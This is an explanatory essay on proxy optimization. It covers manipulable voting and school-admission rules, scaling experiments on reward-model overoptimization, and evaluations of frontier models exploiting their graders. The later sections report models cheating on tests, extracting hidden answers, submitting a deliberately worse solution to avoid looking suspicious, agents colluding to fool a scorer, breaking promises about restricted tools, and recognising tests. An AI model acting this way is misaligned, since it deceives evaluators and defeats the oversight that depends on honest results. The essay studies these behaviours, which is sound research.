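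Suppose a family likes North best and East second, and has high priority at East because it lives nearby. If the family ranks North first and doesn't get in, East may already be full of children with lower priority whose families ranked it first. Ranking East first would have secured a place there. The family has to guess how popular North will be before deciding whether to rank the schools honestly.

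Some Boston parents knew this and met to exchange advice about which schools to rank first. Others listed their true preferences and lost places they could have had. The city replaced the mechanism with deferred acceptance, under which a school accepts children provisionally and can replace them if children with higher priority apply later. The family loses nothing by trying North first, since its priority at East still counts if North rejects it. Honest ranking is therefore a dominant strategy for families. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the result assumes that each family cares only about its own child's school, which restricts the preferences it can have over the whole assignment.

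School officials can't always switch to a strategy-proof rule. In a 2013 paper on reforms in Chicago and England, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez proposed a way to compare the alternatives. They call one rule more manipulable than another if someone can gain by lying under it in every case where someone can under the other, and in some cases where no one can. Chicago abandoned a version of the Boston mechanism for its selective high schools in 2009, after families had already submitted their rankings. The new rule still let applicants list only a few schools, so it remained manipulable, but Pathak and Sönmez showed that it was less manipulable than the old one.

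Unlike Durand's rates, their comparison requires no assumption about how common each set of preferences is. But it can't rank two rules if each resists manipulation in some case where the other doesn't, and it doesn't measure how much anyone gains from manipulation.

Boston school admissions and national elections differ mostly in their incentives. A voter's ballot hardly ever decides who governs, but a family's list often decides where its child goes to school. Admissions also repeat every year, so families can learn from previous results which schools fill up in the first round. A strategy that works for one family can be useful to its neighbors, although they may compete for the same places.

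### What keeps a manipulable rule adequate

A manipulable rule can work well for a long time if many people take part, each has little influence, and they know little about one another's ballots. Having many voters isn't enough, because influence can still be concentrated. An organization that controls 1,000 of a million ballots controls √n of the n ballots, and it doesn't have to persuade other voters or check that they voted as agreed. If a training method lets labelers exaggerate how strongly they feel, one labeler may have as much influence as many others, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' example. A rule that gives everyone an equal vote prevents this, but only if nobody can register twice.

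Not knowing how others will vote discourages manipulation, because a lie based on a wrong guess can elect someone worse. Publishing running totals or repeating the same decision with the same participants removes some of this protection, and accurate predictions of other people's ballots would too. Walsh's results suggest that once a participant has this information, finding a false ballot that gets them a better outcome usually takes little computation.

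The difficulty of coordinating voters is probably the main reason real elections are manipulated less often than Durand's rates would allow. The divided coalition in the runoff example is impractical for 475 strangers, but a single program casting all 475 ballots could split them exactly. So could any group whose members share aims and can easily communicate in private. In such a setting, Durand's rates would predict manipulation better than surveys of human voters, and the difference between IRV and Borda would matter much more than it does today.

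## Experiments that increase optimization against imperfect rewards

Researchers who train AI systems can study these failures by optimizing a proxy in stages and recording a second measure that they trust more. They can increase the optimization pressure by drawing more samples, training for longer, weakening a penalty or using a more capable agent. If the proxy keeps rising after the trusted measure has stalled or fallen, the gap between them gives the size of the failure at that level of pressure. The trusted measure isn't used in training, so training doesn't push the system to exploit that measure's flaws.

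In an early study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found reward hacking in five of nine settings. They varied the agents' size, action precision, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some settings, once capability passed a threshold, the agent suddenly switched to a different kind of behavior and the true reward dropped sharply.

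### Reward models of different sizes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton applied the same design to language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90 percent of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

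They measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so 1,000 samples give 5.9 and 60,000 give 10.0. If the gold score starts at zero, these formulas describe its path:

- Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α determines how fast the score rises at first, and β determines how strongly it then bends down. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. The best-of-N formula has stronger support because they chose it after seeing results only up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

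The formulas also imply that optimization can go far past the peak before the model ends up worse than it started. The gain disappears at four times the peak's divergence under best-of-N and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. If best-of-N peaked at about 400 samples, 60,000 samples would still keep 83 percent of the peak gain, and losing all of it would take more than a billion. These figures extrapolate well beyond the data.

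Larger reward models allowed more optimization because β fell smoothly as they grew. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of 7.4 to about 20 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

The size of the model being optimized mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence. This seems to conflict with Pan and co-authors' finding that more capable agents do more harm, but the conflict may not be real, since Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. Finding a loophole in a hand-written reward may also take some skill, while a learned reward model has errors everywhere.

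Gao and colleagues also matched their results to Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure. Independent, normally distributed noise never makes the goal fall, so they attributed only the difference between the two initial slopes to regressional failure. They attributed the later decline, and so most of β, to extremal failure, because optimization produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. They expected causal failure to look like regressional failure, and they did not expect to see adversarial failure because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies."

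β plausibly reflects extremal failure, but the curve doesn't prove it. Normally distributed errors that vary more among bad responses would also make the gold score rise and then fall.

If the assignment is right, though, it helps predict which failures a remedy can reduce. Suppose developers retrain the reward model on fresh labels k times, at equal distances during optimization. If each round behaves like the first, the formula for reinforcement learning implies a gain of βd log k. The initial slope α stays the same, so fresh labels would reduce extremal failure but not regressional failure. A KL penalty was less useful in these experiments because it had the same effect as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

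### Why the goal rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al.) explains the turning point geometrically. A policy's value is linear in its visit counts, and the possible visit counts form a region with flat walls. An agent that increases its proxy reward as fast as possible moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a wall. It then moves along the wall in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

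Suppose x and y measure how much more often an agent visits each of two places than it did at the start. x can be at most 1 and y at most 2, and the proxy is x + y/2.

| Position (x, y) | Proxy: x + y/2 | If the goal is x − y/2 | If the goal is x + y/5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the wall (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| End of the wall (1, 2) | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |

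Both goals improve until the agent reaches the wall. After that, it can only raise y, which undoes all the progress on the first goal but still helps the second. The angle between the proxy and the goal is 53 degrees for the first goal and 15 degrees for the second, and a smaller angle makes the goal less likely to fall. Increasing the optimization pressure raises the risk of a fall because each new wall turns the agent further from the proxy's direction.

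Karwowski and colleagues increased optimization against imperfect rewards in small simulated environments such as grids, cliffs and random networks of states. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a second, random reward in different proportions. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments. That figure is a poor estimate of how often real proxies fail, because it includes falls of any size and designers don't choose proxies at random. But it does show that a wrong proxy can often be fully optimized without making the true reward fall.

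They also derived a rule for when to stop training. The designer sets an upper limit on the angle between proxy and goal, and training ends when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls below the sine of that angle times the rate in the proxy's own direction. In the example, the rate drops to 45 percent of its initial value at the wall. A designer with a limit of 53 degrees (sine 0.80) would stop there, while one with a limit of 15 degrees (sine 0.26) would continue.

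But suppose the designer knows only that the angle is at most 53 degrees, and the true goal is x + y/5. Stopping at the wall then gives up 0.3 of an available 1.4, or 21 percent. Losses were similar in the experiments, where the rule prevented every fall but gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer sets the limit too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

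### Doing worse than the reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before RLHF. A reward counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does, so a fall from a peak in true reward is not enough by itself. They consider Skalse and colleagues' condition for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive."

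One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But the optimized cars block the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

They also prove a lower limit on how much the goal improves. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

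goal improvement ≥ [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the reference policy's. For each kind of visit, the new policy's frequency is divided by the reference policy's. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. If the new policy spends all its time in situations that fill a tenth of the reference policy's time, and is otherwise the same, χ² is 9.

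A χ² penalty reacts much more strongly to rare behavior than the usual KL penalty does. The earlier policy that produced one-in-a-billion outputs 1 percent of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.15, but a χ² divergence of about 100,000. Penalizing changes in the states a policy visits, instead of in its actions, also detects small changes that add up. In a diabetes simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

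Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
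| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on each proxy produced a policy that did worse than the reference policy. The researchers chose environments already associated with reward hacking, so this result does not measure how common reward hacking is. With the χ² penalty, training on the same proxies produced policies that all beat the reference policy. These policies achieved 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the insulin simulator, but only 11 percent in the pandemic simulator.

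These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, judged by the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that developers can't choose a setting this way when they don't know the true reward. Their own method considers every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, finds the one under which the policy does worst, and trains the policy to do as well as it can in that case. If the proxy has improved by P standard deviations, the goal must have improved by at least

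rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

This is the exact worst case, and Laidlaw and colleagues' limit is an approximation to it. With r = 0.9 and P = 1, they compare as follows:

| χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues' limit | Exact worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 9 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

The exact formula gives a stronger guarantee when the policy has barely moved, but both guarantees end when χ² reaches P²/(1 − r²), or about 5.3 here. The newer method therefore gives a better estimate of the worst case without extending the range in which a developer can rule out reward hacking. With r = 0.3, the value that Liu and colleagues selected for the traffic simulator, that range is tiny, ending when χ² is 10 percent above the lowest value that could produce the same proxy gain.

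They report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and competitive results on the true reward. The better worst-case results are expected, since they trained for the worst case. A more informative test used the traffic and pandemic simulators, where they scored the finished policies on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlations. Their policies scored higher on average, and their scores varied less, over a wide range of correlations. They also found that the earlier method had undertrained the network that estimates how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. As a result, its policies still entered situations that the reference policy never visits, where the correlation provides no guarantee.

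### Experiments with current language models

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with each proxy.

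This peak rises with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explains 99.2 percent of the variation, though log M explains 99.0 percent. Either way, the returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 40 percent, and raising it by another 40 percent would take about 63 billion comparisons. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

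Their theory assumes that response values are normally distributed, in which case no method can gain more than about √(2 × min{K, log M}) standard deviations, where K is the KL divergence it may use. Further optimization doesn't help once K is well past log M, but it need not do harm, because the proxy in their proof is a correct Bayes estimate of each response's value, and choosing the highest Bayes estimate never lowers the expected goal. A shortage of data alone therefore explains a plateau, but the goal falls only if the reward model also estimates values incorrectly from the data it has.

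In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested a much cruder proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correctness. The proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy fell from 50 percent, or chance level, to 7.2 percent.

Almost all of the fall came from missing answers. The share of responses containing an answer in the required format dropped from 90 percent before training to 10.9 percent afterwards. Responses could be no longer than 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the proxy rewarded the model for using all of them, so the answer line at the end often got cut off. This closely resembles what happens to ignored features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing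 to an answer, and they propose a test with a higher token limit.

The size of the failure also depends on the trusted measure. Sahoo and Shenk's "true reward" gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Its average fell only from about 0.10 to 0.035, because the model stopped giving both right and wrong answers. A lawyer's client might care about either measure, depending on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

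Many developers now use a language model as a judge that grades responses against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family every 20 training steps. The scores diverge on both medical and scientific questions. The paper proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the model being trained can't rely on a fixed template.

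*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter reference, counting a criterion as met only if a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously agrees that it is. Individually, these models match human graders about as well as human graders match one another. Because the training judge and the panel apply the same rubric, a gap between their scores must come from the judge. For the same reason, the comparison can't detect anything the rubric omits.

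Changing only a system's prompt, and not the model, can also lead it to exploit a proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an experiment by Wahi in which one revision of a prompt raised a score for the quality of the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The model had only started to copy the expected wording, and it was no more precise at identifying defects, which was the actual goal.

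### Hackable proxies that helped

Nearly all of these proxies are hackable by the unhackability theorem's standard. Yet optimizing Gao and colleagues' proxies typically raised the gold score before lowering it, and roughly four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments ended without any fall in true reward. Optimizing Laidlaw and colleagues' proxies did serious damage when there was no penalty for diverging from the reference policy, but with the penalty it produced policies better than the reference.

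Both patterns are consistent with the theorem. When the goal rises and then falls, the policy at the peak and a later one form a misranked pair of the kind the theorem guarantees. When the goal rises throughout, misranked pairs still exist, but training never moves from the better member of a pair to the worse one. The theorem doesn't describe the path training takes, so it can't predict the point where a proxy stops helping. In the experiments, that point depended on the angle between the rewards, the size of the reward model, the amount of data and the distance from the reference policy.

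The proxy score usually keeps rising after the true reward starts to fall, so it can't be used to find the turning point. Finding it requires independent information about the goal, such as a second measure, a bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, or a correlation between them that still holds in the states the policy is moving toward.

### The limits of a fixed evaluator

These experiments can detect and measure regressional and extremal failure, but only relative to the trusted measure, which can itself be flawed. Gao and colleagues' gold model was an imperfect stand-in for people. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on the "true" reward in their RLHF experiment because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too. Reward models also tend to share errors, and an error shared by the proxy and the trusted measure doesn't appear as a gap between their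 scores, so the measured gap can understate the real loss.

The design also fixes the evaluator in advance. Best-of-N chooses among responses the model would have given anyway. Reinforcement learning can find a judge's weaknesses by trial and error, even when the model knows nothing about the judge. In Liu and colleagues' method, an imaginary opponent chooses the true reward, but the agent doesn't act against its evaluator, so even the worst case isn't adversarial failure.

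*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer by giving the judge known biases to study how they trigger reward hacking. But the researchers choose these biases and build them in before training starts. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish exploiting surface features, such as length, from trying to manipulate a judge or rewrite the tests. Most of the experiments above concern the first kind.

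An optimizer that knew about its evaluator could interfere with the experiment. It might produce good work whenever it expected to be scored on the trusted measure, so that the proxy and trusted scores agreed during the study but diverged later. It might also alter the evaluator, so that the proxy score no longer measured what it did when the researchers fitted their curves. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their scaling laws might stop holding once models could do such things.

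## Frontier models that act on their own scorers

In 2022, Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial failure in their experiments because their language models were too weak for it. Current models can read the files around a task, run programs and reason at length about how someone will score the result, and many exploit their tests. Such exploitation could still be a strong form of extremal failure, in which training pushed a model into behavior that its reward never covered properly. It is adversarial only if the model acts on knowledge of the scorer and has an aim of its own.

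### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models for developers, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

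The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

| A cheating attempt counts as | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| A success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30 percent if the cheats count as failures, 50 percent if they are excluded and 70 percent if they count as successes. Its 50 percent time horizon would therefore be below, at or above 20 hours, respectively.

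Scoring a cheat as a failure makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved the task honestly, though cheats that METR missed push the estimate up. Scoring a cheat as a success gives the model credit for programming when it only found a flaw in the test. Discarding the cheats left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The remaining results may also overstate the model's ability if it cheats mainly where it would otherwise fail. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

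METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol is probably not far ahead of other leading models. The lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Repeating the tasks might narrow the intervals, but METR still wouldn't know which number to believe.

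### How often models exploit their tests

METR didn't publish Sol's cheating rate, and it believes such rates also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. Other evaluators have published rates, but with very different denominators.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave models tool-use tasks and counted the runs with an exploit. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on coding problems that have no honest solution. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes two more measurements. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts at a programming benchmark and judge whether each successful one had retrieved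 a known fix. Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review.

| Measured by | Model | Rate | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thaman | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 0% | Runs on tool-use tasks |
| Thaman | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | Runs on tool-use tasks |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | Runs on impossible coding problems |
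| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | Runs on impossible coding problems |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards | 48% | Runs on difficult or impossible tasks |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | Successful attempts only |
| Transluce | Various coding agents | Nearly 2% (severe cases) | Real coding sessions |

This table is not a ranking. An impossible task leaves a model only two options, to give up or to exploit something, so a model with a 45 percent rate on such tasks could still have a very low rate in ordinary work. Cursor's 63 percent is a share of successes, not of all attempts. If 400 of the 731 attempts had succeeded, 252 would have involved a retrieved fix, or 34 percent of all attempts.

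Task difficulty seems to matter a great deal. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran each model three times on 20 hard programming tasks after removing the answers from the environment. Nearly every model still searched for them, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, but models rarely did so on easy problems. Because Gui chose tasks hard enough to trigger this behavior, the 60 runs per model can't show how common it is elsewhere.

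It isn't clear whether more capable models exploit tests more often. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models did so less often, but couldn't rule out that the exploits had only moved to harder tasks. The benchmark has 145 problems with clear instructions and 9 with ambiguous ones, so a single problem changes the rate on the ambiguous set by 11 percentage points. Rogero describes the evidence from other benchmarks as mixed, with some studies finding that stronger models cheat more and at least one finding the opposite.

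### Representing the scorer

High failure rates alone don't show whether the failures are adversarial or extremal. An agent must represent the scorer in some way to exploit knowledge of how the designer uses the proxy, and there is now fairly direct evidence that some models do represent it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects much of the evidence that frontier models act on their graders, meaning any process that scores their output. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found different internal representations for environments that were easier and harder to exploit. When researchers suppressed the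 model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training. This last result is the most informative because it shows that the representation affected the model's behavior.

Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." The model was taking into account a person who might look at the score afterwards, as well as the scorer. In August, METR and Redwood Research found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI model repository Hugging Face in July 2026 had worked together for days to trick their scorer into accepting cheats, as summarized in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

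### Changing what the scorer rewards

A model could represent its scorer without acting on it, much as an honest student knows that someone will mark the exam. A better test changes what the model believes about the scorer and looks for a change in behavior. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning:

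1. They made two copies of the same version.
2. They trained one copy on invented articles, memos and other documents in which graders reward finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish without it.
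4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Graders reward finishing | Graders reward honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each condition was run about 300 times, so chance can't explain the late difference. Without the reversal in step 2, a model might infer that its developers want whatever the graders reward. In this experiment, following the graders always meant going against OpenAI's leadership. The beliefs went into training documents because a model can recognize a preference in its prompt as a test. When GPT-5.5 was shown a conflict between user and grader, it recognized the test and sided with the user.

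They also checked the method on models with known dispositions. They trained three copies of another model, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time. In a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit tests, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

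The results are limited because the o3 versions had received no safety training, unlike the model OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that graders reward finishing. The large difference therefore comes from the other copy, which mostly kept its promises after learning that graders reward honesty. This is good evidence that the model is sensitive to the scorer, but a model determined to oppose its developers would be unlikely to change its behavior so easily.

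### Persisting against instructions

Telling a model not to exploit a test usually reduces the behavior but doesn't eliminate it. According to the summary of Anthropic's card, such an instruction reduced Mythos Preview's exploitation rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5 to 20 percent and Opus 4.6's from 45 to 37.5 percent. On impossible tasks that involve using a graphical interface, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24 to 31.6 percent.

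A 2025 test by METR, which Rogero reproduces, found even less effect. The model exploited the task in 80 percent of runs under the original prompt. The rate was also 80 percent when the prompt asked it not to cheat, 70 percent when the prompt asked it not to "reward hack", and 95 percent when the prompt asked for methods the designer probably intended. These figures would fit about 20 runs per prompt, in which case the rise from 80 to 95 percent is only three runs.

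*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests a wider range of behavior in eight settings, five of which don't involve coding. In one, a customer service model can avoid bad ratings by withholding the rating link from angry customers. Every model tested exploited most of the settings at least sometimes. Explicit instructions and permission to give up both reduced the rate of exploitation substantially, but not to zero.

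Persistence is the weakest evidence here. A model may fail to follow an instruction because it prioritizes the score, or because an ingrained habit keeps it from applying the instruction.

### A habit without an opposed aim

Gui argues for the second explanation and calls the searches for answers a "learned shortcut." Developers often train coding models on old versions of real software projects, and a badly prepared copy can still contain the later fix. Training then rewards any behavior that finds it. The model learns to look for the fix when it gets stuck, and it keeps looking even in an environment that doesn't contain one. On this account, the failure is extremal, because the reward worked only while the model couldn't reach the answers.

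Højmark and colleagues accept that this can happen. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their work, they give the example of a model that always skips difficult tests without reasoning about the reward. They also note that a model can care about reward and still behave well.

Several predictions distinguish a habit from the pursuit of a score, and both from an aim that opposes the developer's.

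| What the researchers do | A habit | Pursuit of the score | An opposed aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the model's beliefs about what the scorer rewards | Behavior stays the same | Behavior follows the scorer | Behavior follows the scorer while this serves the aim |
| Close a loophole | The model repeats the old move or gives up | The model looks for another | The model looks for another if the risk of detection is acceptable |
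| Let the model trade score for something else | No consistent pattern | The model keeps the score | The model gives up score when the aim requires it |

The o3 results are evidence that the behavior isn't pure habit, at least in the late version. How models respond when loopholes are closed gives similar but weaker evidence. The models in Gui's experiment widened their search when the first places they looked were empty, and Rogero reports that after Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions, agents tried to work around the block. But training could also reinforce a whole sequence of moves, so widening the search may just be a longer habit.

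Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that this training raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, which is consistent with models learning a habit in coding environments and partly carrying it over elsewhere. But they point out another reason, which is that the earlier models often made too little progress in the more complicated settings to exploit anything.

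They also varied how much the models reasoned. More reasoning should reduce exploitation if it is a reflex, because the model can reconsider, and increase it if it is deliberate, because the extra thought helps the model exploit. All the models exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped in three of the six cases. Two Claude models had their highest exploitation rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning. Both reflex and deliberation may well contribute, in proportions that differ between models.

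There is little evidence in the last row of the table. Mythos gave up some score when it submitted a worse solution, but this doesn't show that it had a goal other than reward. If a suspicious result risks rejection, a slightly lower score may be the best way to earn reward. According to the same summary, Anthropic's card reports no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

### Is an optimizer without hostile goals an adversary?

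Manheim and Garrabrant's definition supports classifying a model that acts on its own scorer as a case of adversarial Goodhart. The definition requires an agent with its own aims and knowledge of how the proxy works, but it doesn't require hostility. The rat catchers of Hanoi, for example, only wanted the bounty and had nothing against a city with fewer rats. A model that has learned in training to pursue scores is in much the same position. The noise theorems don't cover such a model, or an applicant who fakes a score to pass a threshold, because the errors in their scores respond to the scorer.

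One objection to calling the model an adversary is that its aim came from the designer's own proxy, while the rat catchers had interests before the bounty. If an aim acquired this way counts as the model's own, then every successful product of reinforcement learning might be an adversary, including the simulated boat that drove in circles to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race. There would then be no distinction between extremal and adversarial failure. Calling the model an adversary also implies more than these exploits show, such as a plan that extends beyond the current task or good behavior during testing to gain influence later.

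The boat is less of a problem than it looks, because it had no representation of a scorer. By contrast, changing the late version of o3's beliefs about the scorer changed what it did. It seems reasonable to call the boat's failure extremal and o3's adversarial in the mild sense of the cobra effect. This evidence doesn't establish adversarial misalignment in a current model, since that would require a goal that came before the reward.

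The remaining disagreement matters most when oversight ends. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek the scorer's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect another objective, for example by avoiding retraining. A better scorer improves the behavior of both. Without a scorer, the first kind has nothing to pursue and may do anything, while the second has a reason to stop cooperating. Their method can't distinguish the two kinds because both follow the scorer while it is present.

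### When a low rate is ambiguous

Better figures for newer models would be only limited evidence that the models had improved. OpenAI reports that Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for Sol. A model could produce this result because it had really improved or because it recognized the test, so the figure rules out only open misbehavior on this kind of task. OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what can be concluded from its alignment tests. Sample size is another limit, since even zero cases in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of 3 percent.

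OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own internal work and reported in its safety overview that Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehavior as Sol. But according to the system card, Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Flags would also fall by half if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitor caught only half as much of it.

METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It wrote that much cleaner behavior in a future model could make it more worried. The warning is sensible, but it can't be a rule for interpreting every result. If frequent cheating shows misalignment and infrequent cheating shows concealment, no test could count in a model's favor. Evidence that a model would find hard to fake, such as its internal activity or its behavior when it has no sign of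 a test, would help more than another low cheating rate.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Individual cases such as Mythos's degraded solution prove that a behavior is possible, which makes them existence claims like the theorems. But people publish these cases because they are remarkable, and don't report how many others were examined, so the cases can't show how often the behavior occurs.

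### Planning for average or worst-case errors

A developer can plan for the average rate of exploitation or for the worst exploit a model could find. The choice depends more on how persistently the model searches than on whether it is hostile. Suppose a test has 20 loopholes and the developer closes 19. If each model only ever tries one loophole, assigned at random, exploitation falls by 95 percent. A model that tries five of the 20 at random will find the remaining loophole a quarter of the time. A model that tries all 20 will always find it, so the repairs don't reduce how often that model exploits the test.

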